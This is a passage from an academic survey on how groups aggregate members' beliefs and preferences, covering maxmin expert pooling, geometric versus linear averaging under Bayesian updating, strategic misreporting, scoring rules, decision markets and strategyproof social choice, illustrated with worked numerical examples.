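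The proofs need outcomes that the agents rank in opposite ways, and there are none if everybody has the same utilities. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, study a decision maker who consults experts about a business venture that would fail if the climate warmed sharply. The experts adopt her utilities, and expert $i$ has a set of probabilities $C_i$ and values an act at its worst case, $J_i(f)$. The decision maker then takes the worst case over a set $\Lambda$ of ways to weight the experts:

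$$J_0(f) = \min_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \sum_i \lambda_i J_i(f).$$

Suppose one expert puts the chance of success between 0.5 and 0.7, another puts it between 0.3 and 0.6, and the decision maker allows the first expert any weight from 0.4 to 0.8. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the experts value the venture at 0.5 and 0.3. The worst weighting gives the first expert 0.4, so the decision maker values the venture at 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. The experts value a bet against the venture at 0.3 and 0.4. The worst weighting for this bet gives the first expert 0.8, so the decision maker values it at 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.32.

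She would get the same figures by first averaging the experts' probabilities in every permitted way, which gives the range [0.38, 0.68], and then applying the maxmin rule to that range. Crès and colleagues prove that the two procedures always give the same result. The experts therefore need to report only what each act is worth to them, not their whole sets of probabilities.

The choice of $\Lambda$ determines how much a lone dissenter affects the decision maker's range of probabilities. If nine experts give an event a probability of 0.4 and one gives it 0.1, a decision maker who allows every weighting uses the range from 0.1 to 0.4. She would use the same range if nine had said 0.1 and one had said 0.4. If she instead allows each expert a weight between 0.05 and 0.15, her range is 0.355 to 0.385 in the first case and 0.115 to 0.145 in the second.

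For a fixed group of experts, ordinary unanimity is too weak to yield this formula. Suppose one expert thinks the probability of an event is at least one half, another thinks it is at most one half, and the decision maker settles on exactly one half. She respects every preference they share, but she is certain of the probability although neither expert is. Crès and colleagues rule this out with a stronger condition. If every expert values an act at least as highly as the average of their own values for some other acts, the decision maker must also value it at least as highly as the average of her own values for those acts. In the example, the experts value a bet on the event at 0.5 and 0, and a bet against it at 0 and 0.5. Each expert's average for the two bets is 0.25, so each values a certain 0.25 as highly as that average. The decision maker values both bets at 0.5, so she values the certain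 0.25 below her average, which violates the condition.

In *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, Hill (2012) shows that ordinary unanimity is enough if a single rule must work for every possible group of experts and the decision maker's value for an act depends only on the experts' values for it. The decision maker in the example in effect adopts whichever expert's value is higher. If the experts held exact probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, that rule would value a bet on the event and a bet against it at 0.7 each, but a coin toss between them at only 0.5. No maxmin preference allows this, because under maxmin a mixture of two equally valued acts is never worth less than either act.

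When there are two experts and the permitted weights form an interval from $\tfrac12 - a$ to $\tfrac12 + a$, the formula becomes

$$J_0(f) = \tfrac12\big[J_1(f) + J_2(f)\big] - a\,\big|J_1(f) - J_2(f)\big|,$$

the average value minus a penalty for disagreement. Crès and colleagues report that Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Christophe Vergnaud independently derived the rule for this case and defined what it means for one decision maker to be more averse to conflict between experts than another. With $a = 0.2$, an act that the experts value at 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.45, and it loses to an act that both value at 0.5.

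The rule also treats disagreement between experts differently from doubt they share. If both experts put an event's probability between 0.3 and 0.7, a bet on it is worth 0.3 whatever $a$ is. If one says exactly 0.3 and the other exactly 0.7, the bet is worth 0.42 with $a = 0.2$, and it falls to 0.3 only if the decision maker allows every weighting of the two experts. The higher value seems right if she thinks each expert's precision reflects real knowledge, but too generous if she suspects overconfidence.

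### Members who want different things

Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors*, consider agents like Ruth and Sam, who each have exact probabilities and their own utilities. They assume that the group follows the maxmin rule and require it to respect only two kinds of unanimity: shared preferences between gambles whose probabilities the members agree on, and shared judgments about which events are likelier. The group meets these conditions exactly when its utility is a weighted average of the members' utilities and its set of probabilities contains only weighted averages of the members' probabilities.

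Both owners think a canal is at least as likely as an event with a known chance of 0.3, and that the absence of a canal is at least as likely as an event with a known chance of 0.2. The group's set of probabilities for the canal must therefore lie inside [0.3, 0.8]. The set may be smaller than this interval, or even a single point. When the owners agree on an event's probability, the group has no ambiguity about that event.

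Alon and Gayer need a third axiom to obtain the whole interval. Li (2022), in *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion*, replaces all three axioms with a single condition. The planner must prefer an act $f$ to an act $g$ if there is some reasonable belief under which $g$ does worse for everybody than $f$ does under any reasonable belief. A maxmin planner satisfies this condition exactly when the planner's utility is a weighted sum of the agents' utilities and the planner's set contains all the reasonable beliefs and no others.

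The condition has caution built into it. Suppose the prize is a sale and the alternative is a flood, which both owners consider worse. The group must then prefer a known 0.35 chance of the sale to a bet on the canal, because the canal's probability might be only 0.3. Ruth would rather bet on the canal, which she considers 80% likely. The condition can therefore overrule an owner even when both owners want the same prize, so it is not simply a weaker form of unanimity.

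The same approach works for agents who each have a set of probabilities. If the group applies a two-way version of the experts' averaging condition, so that it must also follow the experts when they value an act *no more* highly than an average, $\Lambda$ reduces to one fixed weighting. If the group applies this condition only to gambles between two outcomes that everybody ranks the same way, and applies ordinary unanimity to outcomes that are certain, it averages the members' sets and adds their utilities separately. With equal weights, Ruth's [0.4, 0.8] and Sam's [0.2, 0.5] give the group [0.3, 0.65]. This method covers cautious agents with different tastes, whom the impossibility theorems exclude, but only because it ignores their shared preferences about acts such as keeping the field.

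### What caution contributes

| Group's rule | Unanimity it respects | Complete ranking | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bewley preference, where members' sets overlap | All, for members with Bewley preferences | No | Under each probability separately |
| Sum of members' maxmin values | All | Yes | For known probabilities only, and it violates dominance |
| Lowest value that any member gives | Weak Pareto | Yes | Not even for known probabilities |
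| Worst weighting of experts | All, but the experts must share one utility function | Yes | For known probabilities only |
| Maxmin with averages of members' probabilities | Restricted | Yes | For known probabilities only |

In the last row, weakening unanimity makes the compromise possible. Alon and Gayer's conditions allow the group's set to shrink to a single average, which is the linear pool that Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler had already obtained by restricting unanimity to events whose probabilities everyone agrees on. The compromise therefore does not need ambiguity, and ambiguity would not produce one without the restriction. In the experts' case, a shared utility function takes the place of the restriction, and it also permits linear pooling.

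Caution affects which act the group chooses. Suppose Ruth's utilities have a weight of 0.8 and Sam's 0.2, and an offer for the field is worth 0.5 to the group. A group that averages their probabilities to 0.55 values keeping the field at 0.53, so it keeps the field. A maxmin group that uses the whole range from 0.3 to 0.8 values keeping it at only 0.38, so it sells. The maxmin group does not have to weigh Ruth's forecast against Sam's, but in practice it acts on Sam's whenever the canal would benefit the group and on Ruth's whenever the canal would harm it.

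## How the group should learn from evidence

The rules so far derive a group's preferences from its members' present beliefs. When evidence arrives, the group can either update its earlier probability by Bayes' rule or combine its members' updated probabilities. Under linear pooling with fixed weights, the two methods usually give different answers.

Suppose Alice gives a red cake a probability of 0.8, Bob gives it 0.2, and the group weights them equally. Before anyone opens the box, a sensor reports that the cake is red. Both owners know that the sensor is right four times in five, whatever the colour. If the group averages first, it starts at 0.5 and updates to

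$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8.$$

If the owners update first, Alice's probability moves to 0.64/0.68, or about 0.94, and Bob's moves to 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. Their new probabilities average only about 0.72.

A group that averages afresh after each piece of evidence can accept bets that together lose money whatever the sensor reports. Before the report, the group will agree to pay $79 for a ticket that pays $100 if the cake is red, with the sale going ahead only if the sensor reports red. By its current probabilities, the ticket would be worth $80 after a red report. But once the sensor reports red, the group values the ticket at $72 and will sell it back for $73, losing $6. Suppose it has also accepted a side bet that wins $3 on a red report and loses $2.90 on a green one, because it considers the two reports equally likely. In total, it then loses $3 if the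 sensor reports red and $2.90 if it reports green.

The two answers differ because the owners did not predict the report equally well. Alice gave a red report a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and Bob gave it 0.32. If we apply Bayes' rule to an average of probabilities with weights $w_i$, we get

$$p_0(H \mid E) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(E)\,p_i(H \mid E)}{\sum_i w_i\,p_i(E)}$$

for any hypothesis $H$ and evidence $E$. The result is still an average of the members' updated beliefs, but each weight has been multiplied by the probability that the member gave to the evidence. With weights of 0.68 and 0.32, the average of 0.94 and 0.5 is 0.8, as it should be.

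The robot's priority weights change by the same factor. Critch and Russell describe their procedure as algebraically similar to Bayesian updating but meaningfully different. Their weights apply to the owners' utilities as well as their beliefs. By contrast, if a planner averages beliefs and adds utilities separately, a good prediction by Alice gives her forecasts more influence but does not entitle her to more cake.

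Geometric averaging also removes the conflict, and its weights never change. With equal weights, the group multiplies the two members' probabilities for each state, takes the square root, and rescales the results to sum to 1. When there are only two states, this means taking the geometric mean of the odds. Alice's odds of 4 to 1 and Bob's of 1 to 4 average to even odds, and updating on the report raises these to 4 to 1. If Alice and Bob update first, their odds become 16 to 1 and 1 to 1, and the geometric mean is again 4 to 1.

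| Method | Probability of red after the report |
|---|---|
| Average, then update | 0.80 |
| Update, then average with equal weights | 0.72 |
| Update, then average with weights of 0.68 and 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Geometric average, in either order | 0.80 |

Geometric and linear averaging give the same result here only because the owners' opinions are symmetrical. If Bob had started at 0.5, the group would have started at 0.65 under linear averaging and 0.67 under geometric averaging.

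### Which groups update like one person

Dietrich asks which groups can maximize expected utility at every moment and update as a Bayesian would. He illustrates the problem with a new version of the duel, in which the second gentleman may have a superior weapon. The first gentleman assigns a utility of 1 to winning and −5 to losing. The second, who is reckless, assigns 1 to winning and 0 to losing. Both assign 0 to not dueling.

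| State | First gentleman's probability | Second gentleman's probability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first is stronger and would win | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| The second is stronger and would win | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| The second has a superior weapon and would win | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.4 |

If the group weights the two men's utilities equally, it values a win for the first gentleman at 0.5 and a win for the second at −2. If it also averages their beliefs, it values the duel at −0.75 and rejects it. The same averaged beliefs imply that the duel would be worth about 0.08 if there were no superior weapon, so the group should plan to fight in that case. But when everyone learns that there is no such weapon, the two men's probabilities that the first would win become 0.94 and 0.5. Their average is 0.72, which makes the duel worth −0.19, so the group abandons its plan even though the plan was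 made for this case. A group that averages beliefs geometrically values the duel at −0.74 before learning this and at 0.01 afterward, as Bayes' rule requires.

Dietrich considers rules that turn any set of members' preferences into a group preference, and imposes three conditions:

- Dynamic rationality: when all members learn the same event, the group's new preferences are its old ones conditional on that event.
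- Minimal Pareto: if the members have the same probability for every event, and all are indifferent between two acts, so is the group.
- Continuity: small changes in the members' preferences never cause a jump in the group's.

He assumes that there is always at least one state that every member considers possible. When the members' values are fixed, he proves that a rule meets the three conditions exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant, and its probability for each state $s$ is proportional to

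$$p_1(s)^{v_1} \times p_2(s)^{v_2} \times \dots \times p_n(s)^{v_n},$$

where no exponent is negative and the exponents sum to 1. If values can change too, the weights may depend on them, but they may never depend on beliefs.

The easier half of the proof concerns the utilities. Learning changes the members' beliefs but not their values, so dynamic rationality requires the group's values to stay the same too. Dietrich shows that a short chain of learning steps can connect any two sets of member beliefs. The group's utility must therefore be the same as if the members shared all their beliefs, in which case Harsanyi's theorem makes it a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

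For the beliefs, suppose everyone learns that one of two states, $s$ and $t$, is the true one. The only opinions left are how likely each member considers $s$ relative to $t$, and learning does not change those ratios. It must not change the group's ratio either, so the group's ratio depends only on the members' ratios:

$$\frac{p_0(s)}{p_0(t)} = F\!\left(\frac{p_1(s)}{p_1(t)}, \dots, \frac{p_n(s)}{p_n(t)}\right).$$

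Dietrich shows that the same function $F$ applies to every pair of states. For any third state $r$, each member's ratio of $s$ to $r$ is their ratio of $s$ to $t$ multiplied by their ratio of $t$ to $r$, and the same is true of the group's ratios. So if we multiply two lists of ratios entry by entry, $F$ of the product must equal the product of the two values of $F$. Taking logarithms turns this into Cauchy's functional equation, whose only continuous solutions are weighted sums. Undoing the logarithms shows that $F$ is a product of powers of the members' ratios. The exponents must sum to 1, because otherwise the group would depart from a belief that all its members hold, and continuity rules out negative exponents.

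The proof needs at least three states, and the theorem fails when there are exactly two. With two states, any informative event identifies the true one, so linear averaging also updates correctly. The cake example has four states because each colour can come with either report.

The requirement that pooling and updating give the same result in either order is older than Dietrich's paper. Madansky introduced it in 1964 as "External Bayesianity", for statisticians who have different priors but agree on how probable the data are under each hypothesis. Geometric pooling satisfies that version too, though it is not the only reasonable rule that does.

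### The price in unanimity

Dietrich's minimal Pareto condition applies only if members agree about everything. It is much weaker than the condition Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler used to derive linear pooling, which applies whenever members agree about the events that matter for a choice. Dietrich wants to exclude agreements that are "indirectly spurious". For example, British voters might agree on the probability that leaving the European Union would harm the economy, but for conflicting reasons. Some believe it would because they think the government's advisers said so and told the truth, and others because they think the advisers denied it and were mistaken.

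The weaker condition also releases the group from agreements that look sound. Suppose the cake may be yellow as well as red or green:

| | Red | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Bob | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Linear average | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.15 |
| Geometric average | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

Alice and Bob assign the same probability to yellow, but geometric pooling gives the group a probability almost twice as high because the two disagree about red and green. Both would rather have a known 0.2 chance of a prize than a bet on yellow, but the group would rather have the bet.

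The result also depends on how the group describes the states. If it distinguishes only "yellow" from "not yellow", the geometric average for yellow is 0.15. Dietrich acknowledges that linear averaging does better here because it gives 0.15 under both descriptions. He replies that an ideal agent always uses the finest possible description, and that real people change their own probabilities when they become aware of finer possibilities, so no rule is robust in practice. The reply does not help in this example, because neither Alice's nor Bob's probability for yellow changes with the description.

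Dietrich conjectures that no reasonable rule could satisfy both dynamic rationality and the stronger Pareto condition, unless one member supplies all the group's beliefs. A rule that satisfied both would have to average beliefs both linearly and geometrically.

### Agreement that survives the evidence

Learning can also help a planner decide which agreements to respect. *Bayesian social aggregation with accumulating evidence* (Pivato, 2022) considers agents who disagree about the laws behind a process and update their beliefs as they watch it unfold. Its "eventual Pareto" principle applies only to preferences that remain stable in the long run.

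Ruth and Sam's agreement to keep their field would not last if news from the county nearly settled the question of the canal. Sam would rather sell if the canal became nearly certain, and Ruth would rather sell if it were nearly ruled out. But both also prefer a sale to a lottery that gives an orchard with a known probability of 0.55 and pasture otherwise, and no news about the canal will change that preference.

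Pivato proves that a planner who follows the principle must add up the agents' utilities but may hold almost any beliefs. Those beliefs need only meet a weak compatibility condition, which Pivato and Tchouante describe as roughly a common overlap in what the agents consider possible. The planner can therefore choose how to combine beliefs separately from how to combine utilities, whereas Dietrich's theorem fixes both together. Pivato's result helps less with the decision about the field itself, because the owners must answer the buyer before the county decides.

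### When the order may reasonably matter

*(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* challenges the assumption that a good rule must give the same answer whether the group combines its members' opinions before or after updating on the evidence. In one example, two experts advise a decision maker about a possible disease outbreak. The optimist assigns probability 0.9 to no outbreak and 0.1 to a mild one, while the pessimist is certain of a severe one. Everyone then learns that there is an outbreak. The optimist is now certain that it is mild, and the pessimist is still certain that it is severe.

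A decision maker who meets the experts only at this point, and considers them equally credible, should give each possibility a probability of one half. A decision maker who heard their original forecasts knows that the optimist gave an outbreak only a 0.1 chance. If she averages those forecasts equally and then updates, she gives "mild" a probability of 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. The two can reasonably reach different conclusions because they have different information about the experts' credibility.

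This is a good defence of a decision maker who arrives too late to hear the original forecasts, but not of a group that heard them and ignored them, as the group that lost money on the ticket did.

The paper proposes a weaker requirement, that the order of pooling and updating should not matter when the experts agree on the probability of every state that the evidence rules out. They must then have assigned the evidence the same probability, so it gives no reason to trust one expert more than another. Linear pooling meets this requirement because the formula for updating an average then multiplies every weight by the same number. The paper also proves a converse. A decision maker who meets the requirement must use linear pooling if she also respects the experts' shared preferences, values an act more highly whenever they all do, and obeys the sure-thing principle.

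But if the order must never matter, she has to copy one expert. Dietrich's geometric rules avoid this result only because they can violate a preference that all the experts share, even when the experts have the same values, as the yellow cake example shows.

Letting the weights depend on the experts' current beliefs doesn't rescue averaging unless one expert gets all the weight, as Dietrich notes. In the outbreak example, suppose the decision maker always wants even odds when each expert is certain of a different state. If everyone learns that there is an outbreak, she ends at even odds only if the optimist's original weight was 10/11. If everyone learns instead that there is no *mild* outbreak, the optimist becomes certain that there is none, and the original weight must have been 10/19, but she can't have used both weights. Weights based on predictive success avoid this problem because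 they depend on past forecasts as well as current beliefs. They also fall outside Dietrich's theorem, which covers only rules that use current preferences alone.

### Evidence that only one member has

To reweight members by predictive success, the group has to know what the evidence was and how probable each member considered it beforehand. If only Alice sees the sensor's report and she tells the group only her new probability of 0.94, the group cannot work out how well Bob predicted the report.

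Geometric averaging needs no such record, and it can handle some private evidence. Dietrich shows that if every member's beliefs have positive weight, the group updates correctly even when only one member learns that an event has occurred. That member then gives probability zero to every state the event excludes, and the group does too, because a single zero makes the whole product zero.

In Mongin's urn, for instance, each person draws a white ball, and "both white" is then the only one of the four possible pairs that neither person can rule out. A group that takes the geometric average of their probabilities for each pair is therefore certain, correctly, that the number of white balls is even. A linear average leaves the probability of an even number at 0.1.

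The method works only if the group combines its members' probabilities for the pairs of balls. If it combines only their probabilities for an even number, its probability stays at 0.1 too. A geometric average also stays at 0.9 in the earlier case where Alice's and Bob's independent clues both pointed to red and together justified 0.99. Giving each owner an exponent of 1 would produce the right answer here, but the group would then also depart from beliefs its members share when they have no separate evidence, which violates minimal Pareto.

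The error is largest for rare events. Suppose one cake in a hundred is blue, and two independent clues are each ten times as likely to appear if the cake is blue as if it is not. Either clue alone raises the probability of blue to about 0.09, but both together raise it to about 0.5. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, argue that people overlook this effect, and that common ways of combining signals give results dramatically different from Bayesian ones.

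### Members who keep being wrong

The two stable methods differ most in how they treat a poor forecaster. In the earlier example of the daily cakes, Alice always gives a 0.6 chance of red and Bob 0.4, so each red cake multiplies her weight relative to Bob's by 1.5. A geometric group with equal weights considers every sequence of colours equally likely, because each cake contributes the same factor, $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4}$, whatever its colour.

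| Red cakes in the first 100 | Next cake red: average weighted by success | Next cake red: geometric average |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 55 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

If 60% of the bakery's cakes really are red, the group that gives more weight to whoever has predicted well soon relies on Alice, while the geometric group never learns. Under the geometric group's own probabilities, past cakes are no evidence about future ones, so it can't reduce Bob's influence after he predicts badly without breaking Bayes' rule.

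But if half of the cakes are red, the geometric group is right, and the group that follows success is often misled. In more than a third of such series, the first 100 cakes include at least 55 or at most 45 red ones, which gives one owner over 98% of the weight. The group that follows success in effect assumes that either Alice or Bob has the correct theory, so it cannot conclude that both are wrong. The choice of method matters much less if each owner learns from the cakes, because their forecasts then converge.

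The contrast is sharper when opinions are extreme. If Alice gives red a probability of 0.5 and Bob gives it 0.0001, their equally weighted linear average is about 0.25, but their geometric average is only about 0.01. If the cake is red, the group that adjusts weights by predictive success cuts Bob's weight to about 0.0002, while the geometric group leaves it at one half. If Bob considers red impossible, the geometric group must too, however confident Alice is, and its updated probabilities would be undefined if the cake were red.

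## When members misreport their beliefs

A group can combine only the beliefs its members report, and a member who cares what the group does may have reason to misreport theirs. Suppose two partners can invest in a pump business that will succeed only if the county builds the canal. Each gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1 if it fails, so each wants to invest if the canal's probability is above 0.5. They have finished discussing the canal and still disagree, so they agree to invest if the average of their reported probabilities exceeds 0.5.

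The first partner believes the business will make money with probability 0.6, and the second reports 0.3. If the first reports honestly, the average is 0.45, below the 0.5 needed to invest. If the first reports 0.8, the average rises to 0.55 and they invest, which by the first partner's own belief has an expected gain of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The second partner can respond by reporting 0.1, which brings the average back to 0.45. If they reach reports of 1 and 0, the reports show only which side of 0.5 each partner is on, as a vote would. Geometric averaging is even easier to exploit, because a partner can block the investment alone by reporting 0. Both partners want the business to make money, so a disagreement about facts is enough to give them a reason to exaggerate.

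### Hedging under priority weights

The robot that settles Alice and Bob's bet can be manipulated in the same way. With equal initial weights, it gives the whole cake to an owner whose priority weight for the observed colour is more than twice the other's, and otherwise splits it. In effect, each owner divides 100 points between red and green. Bob honestly puts 10 on red and 90 on green. Alice's honest report would put 90 on red, but she needs only a little over 20 there to win a red cake. If she reports 50% for each colour instead, she still gets all of a red cake, and the robot splits a green one because Bob's 90 points are less than twice her 50.

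By her true beliefs, this policy is worth 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29 to Alice, compared with 27 if she is honest. Bob now expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than he would get from an even split. Any report between 20% and 55% for red has the same effect, so Alice does not need to know Bob's beliefs exactly.

Bob can hedge too. The table shows what each pair of reports is worth to Alice and Bob, by their true beliefs:

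| | Bob reports honestly | Bob reports 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Alice reports honestly | 27 and 27 | 18 and 29 |
| Alice reports 50% | 29 and 18 | 20 and 20 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each owner does better by reporting 50%, whichever of these reports the other makes. But if both report 50%, they lose the bet's entire advantage over an even split, and neither can gain by switching to any other report.

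Allowing finer divisions does not remove the incentive to misreport. When Alice and Bob divide $100 and have logarithmic utilities, honest reports give her $90 if the colour is red and $10 if it is green. If Bob reports honestly, Alice does best by claiming that the probability of red is about 63%. She then gets about $4 less if the colour is red and about $19 more if it is green.

Critch and Russell avoid the problem by assuming that the owners' beliefs are common knowledge. They recommend that later bargaining models allow for some transparency between the parties, since people and institutions can partly detect one another's intentions.

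### Paying for accuracy

A common way to obtain honest forecasts is to pay for them with a scoring rule, which fixes the payment once the outcome is known. The quadratic rule, for example, pays

$$S(p,\omega) = 2p(\omega) - \sum_{\omega'} p(\omega')^2$$

for the forecast $p$ when the outcome is $\omega$. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, call a rule proper if an honest report maximizes the forecaster's expected payment, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. A flat fee of $5 is proper, but it gives nobody a reason to be accurate.

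Every strictly proper rule comes from a strictly convex curve, one that bends upward everywhere. For an event that either happens or does not, the curve is a function of the event's probability. Reporting $p$ selects the tangent that touches the curve at $p$, and the expected payment is that tangent's height at the forecaster's true belief $q$. A tangent lies below the curve except where it touches, so the forecaster maximizes the expected payment by reporting $q$. Under the quadratic rule, reporting $p$ instead of $q$ lowers the expected payment by $2(p-q)^2$.

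This works for a forecaster who cares only about the expected payment, but the partners also care about the investment. Suppose they multiply the quadratic score by a factor $k$ and measure it in the same units as their profits. To get the investment approved, the first partner has to report more than 0.7 instead of 0.6, which lowers that partner's expected score by at least $0.02k$ and raises their expected profit by 0.2. A factor of 10 is therefore enough to keep that partner honest. But if the second partner had reported 0.39, the first would have needed to report only slightly more than 0.61. That would lower the expected score by only about $0.0002k$, so deterring the lie would take a factor of 1,000. No fixed factor deters every lie, although with a larger factor only smaller lies are profitable.

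Craig Boutilier proposed a different solution in 2012, which Chen and colleagues describe. The decision maker compensates the expert for any loss from a decision that goes against the expert's interests. The expert is then indifferent between the possible decisions and cares only about the score. For the first partner, somebody else would take over the partner's gains and losses from the business. The decision maker has to know how much the expert has at stake, and an expert who has to report that too might exaggerate it.

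### Forecasts that decide what gets tested

The partners will find out whether the county builds the canal even if they do not invest. But a group often needs to know what would happen under each of several actions, and it will observe only the result of the one it takes. Paying experts for accuracy can then fail to get honest reports, even when the experts have no stake in the decision.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets for this purpose in 1999. In an ordinary prediction market run with a scoring rule, experts revise a public forecast one after another, and each receives the score of the new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced. A decision market runs one such market for each action. The decision maker takes the action that looks best when the markets close, pays out on that action's market and cancels the others.

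Chen and colleagues give an example of a company that will invest in either solar or wind energy. The current forecasts give solar a 2/3 chance of a profit and wind 2/5. The last expert to trade agrees about wind but believes that solar has only a 1/3 chance. If she corrects the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, cancels the solar market and pays her nothing, because she did not improve the wind forecast. If she also claims that wind has no chance of a profit, the company invests in solar, and she collects an expected reward of 2 × (1/3)² = 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast. She therefore has an incentive to misreport her belief about wind, which leads the company to choose the worse investment. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm first noticed this problem in 2010.

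Chen and colleagues prove that honest forecasts are strictly best for the experts only if the company takes every action with positive probability. Suppose it takes the action that looks better with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, and divides each payment by the probability of the action it took. Correcting the solar forecast is now worth 2/9 to the expert whichever action looks better, because the less likely a payment is, the larger it is in proportion. Her false claim about wind gains her nothing and costs her an expected 2 × (2/5)² = 0.32, so she does better by being honest.

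The drawback is that the company knowingly takes the worse action one time in twenty. That may be tolerable for two similar investments, but few people would accept a 5% chance of a duel for the sake of better forecasts. The company could reduce the probability to one in a thousand, but it would then have to multiply the rare payments by a thousand. It must also keep its promise to randomize, even though it would prefer to take the better action for certain once the forecasts are complete. If experts expect it to break that promise, they have the same incentives as in the original market.

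Even with randomization, the guarantee applies only to experts who consider one forecast at a time. An expert who can trade twice may mislead the others first and profit later by correcting them. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) addresses how to run such markets by trading securities.

A company that does not need the probabilities can ask a single expert to recommend an action and pay her a bonus if the action makes a profit. She then recommends wind, and the company can follow her advice every time. Chen and colleagues show that this method works for a broad class of decision makers, including anyone who maximizes expected value. But it offers no way to combine the opinions of several experts.

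### Rules that need no payments

The experts in these markets care only about money, whereas Alice and Bob care about the cake. In *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, Bahel and Sprumont (2020) studied groups whose members care about the outcome and don't pay each other. Each agent reports probabilities and utilities, and a rule selects an act. The rule is strategyproof if no agent can gain by misreporting them, whatever the others report.

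Bahel and Sprumont assume finitely many states and at least three outcomes, with every act available. Their agents maximize subjective expected utility and are never indifferent between two acts. Like Hylland and Zeckhauser, they want one rule for every combination of beliefs and values. They also require unanimity, which means only that the group must choose an act if it is everyone's favourite. An agent's favourite act yields that agent's favourite outcome in every state, so this condition is far weaker than the ex ante Pareto principle.

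A famous theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite shows that when voters may rank three or more options in any order, a strategyproof rule under which every option can win must be a dictatorship. That theorem doesn't apply here, because expected utility excludes most rankings of acts. Bahel and Sprumont prove that other rules exist, but that all of them have the same simple form. In every state, the group must choose some agent's favourite outcome, and only the reported beliefs may affect whose favourite it is. There are three basic ways to assign the states:

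- A constant rule fixes in advance which agent decides in each state.
- Under a "bilaterally dictatorial" rule, one agent picks the likeliest event, in that agent's opinion, from a fixed menu. A second agent decides in the remaining states.
- Under a "bilaterally consensual" rule, two agents each start with a fixed event and swap if each considers the other's event likelier.

A group may also divide the states into blocks and use a different method and a different pair of agents for each block. So at most two agents' preferences can affect the outcome in any given state.

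Adding a third agent can give someone a reason to misreport her beliefs. Suppose three councillors, Ann, Bob and Chuck, each get one of three horses in a race, and whoever has the winning horse decides where to build an airport. Ann is asked which horse is most likely to win, and she gets the horse she names. If she names horse 1, Bob gets horse 2 and Chuck gets horse 3. If she names horse 3, Bob gets horse 1 and Chuck gets horse 2. Ann gives horses 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 0.52, 0.12 and 0.36. She likes Bob's favourite site almost as much as her own and considers Chuck's the worst. If she truthfully names horse 1, there is a 0.64 chance that she or Bob will decide. If she names horse 3, that chance rises to 0.88.

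The consensual rule can settle the original cake bet with honest reports. Suppose that by default the robot gives the cake to Bob if it is red and to Alice if it is green, an arrangement each values at 3. Alice thinks red is likelier and Bob thinks green is likelier, so they swap, and each now expects 27. If Alice hedged by reporting slightly less than 50% for red, she would still get the cake only if it was green, and would expect only 3.

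But this rule can never split the cake. If Alice gives red a probability of 0.6 and Bob gives it 0.4, they still swap, and the bet is worth 18 to each of them, which is less than half a cake would be worth.

A simpler rule does better here. The robot splits the cake unless both owners vote for the bet. Neither owner can gain by voting dishonestly, because a vote matters only when the other owner has voted for the bet, and then it decides between two options. Bahel and Sprumont note that voting between two fixed acts is strategyproof. Their theorem excludes this kind of rule because it violates unanimity. Even if both owners wanted Alice to have the whole cake, neither option would give it to her for certain.

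| Rule | Worth to each owner if both are 90% sure | Worth to each owner if both are 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Priority weights, honest reports | 27 | 20 |
| Priority weights, both report 50% | 20 | 20 |
| Consensual swap | 27 | 18 |
| Vote between the bet and the split | 27 | 20 |

The vote does as well as honest priority weights in both columns, but somebody has to choose the two options without using the reports. Suppose Alice is 90% sure of red and Bob is only 60% sure of green. The full bet is worth 18 to Bob, so he votes against it. Both would have accepted a bet in which the robot splits a red cake half the time, since that is worth 22.5 to Alice and 22 to Bob. But if the robot tailored the bet to their reported beliefs, they would again have a reason to misreport.

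### How much efficiency honesty costs

The loss can be large for rules that satisfy unanimity. In Bahel and Sprumont's main example, Ann and Bob must choose a site for an airport. Ann values site $a$ at 1, site $b$ at 0.99 and site $c$ at 0, while Bob values $c$ at 1, $b$ at 0.99 and $a$ at 0. Site $b$ is the obvious compromise, but a strategyproof rule that respects unanimity can never select it because it is neither person's favourite. If the rule did select $b$ here, it would also have to select it when Ann and Bob valued it barely above their worst site, and one of them could then gain by lying. The rule can instead let a race between two horses decide who chooses, with one horse assigned to each person. If Ann and Bob each consider their own horse 60% likely to win, each expects 0.6 from the race, compared with 0.99 from the compromise.

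The same kind of example shows that a strategyproof rule can satisfy the ex ante Pareto principle only if it is a dictatorship. Every other rule in the class sometimes selects a gamble between two people's favourites when both would prefer the compromise. No rule in the class can treat all agents alike. In the cake example, if both owners think red is more likely, the one who holds red by default has the advantage.

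Beliefs about events that bear on the decision are the hardest to use. In a second theorem, Bahel and Sprumont let the available outcomes vary from state to state, and find that under a strategyproof and unanimous rule, reported beliefs can affect only how the group assigns states with the same available outcomes. Suppose Ruth and Sam can choose an orchard, a sale or a lease with the canal, and pasture, a sale or a lease without it. The two sets differ, so such a rule would have to ignore the owners' beliefs about the canal. It could still use their beliefs about an event that doesn't change their options, such as a horse race.

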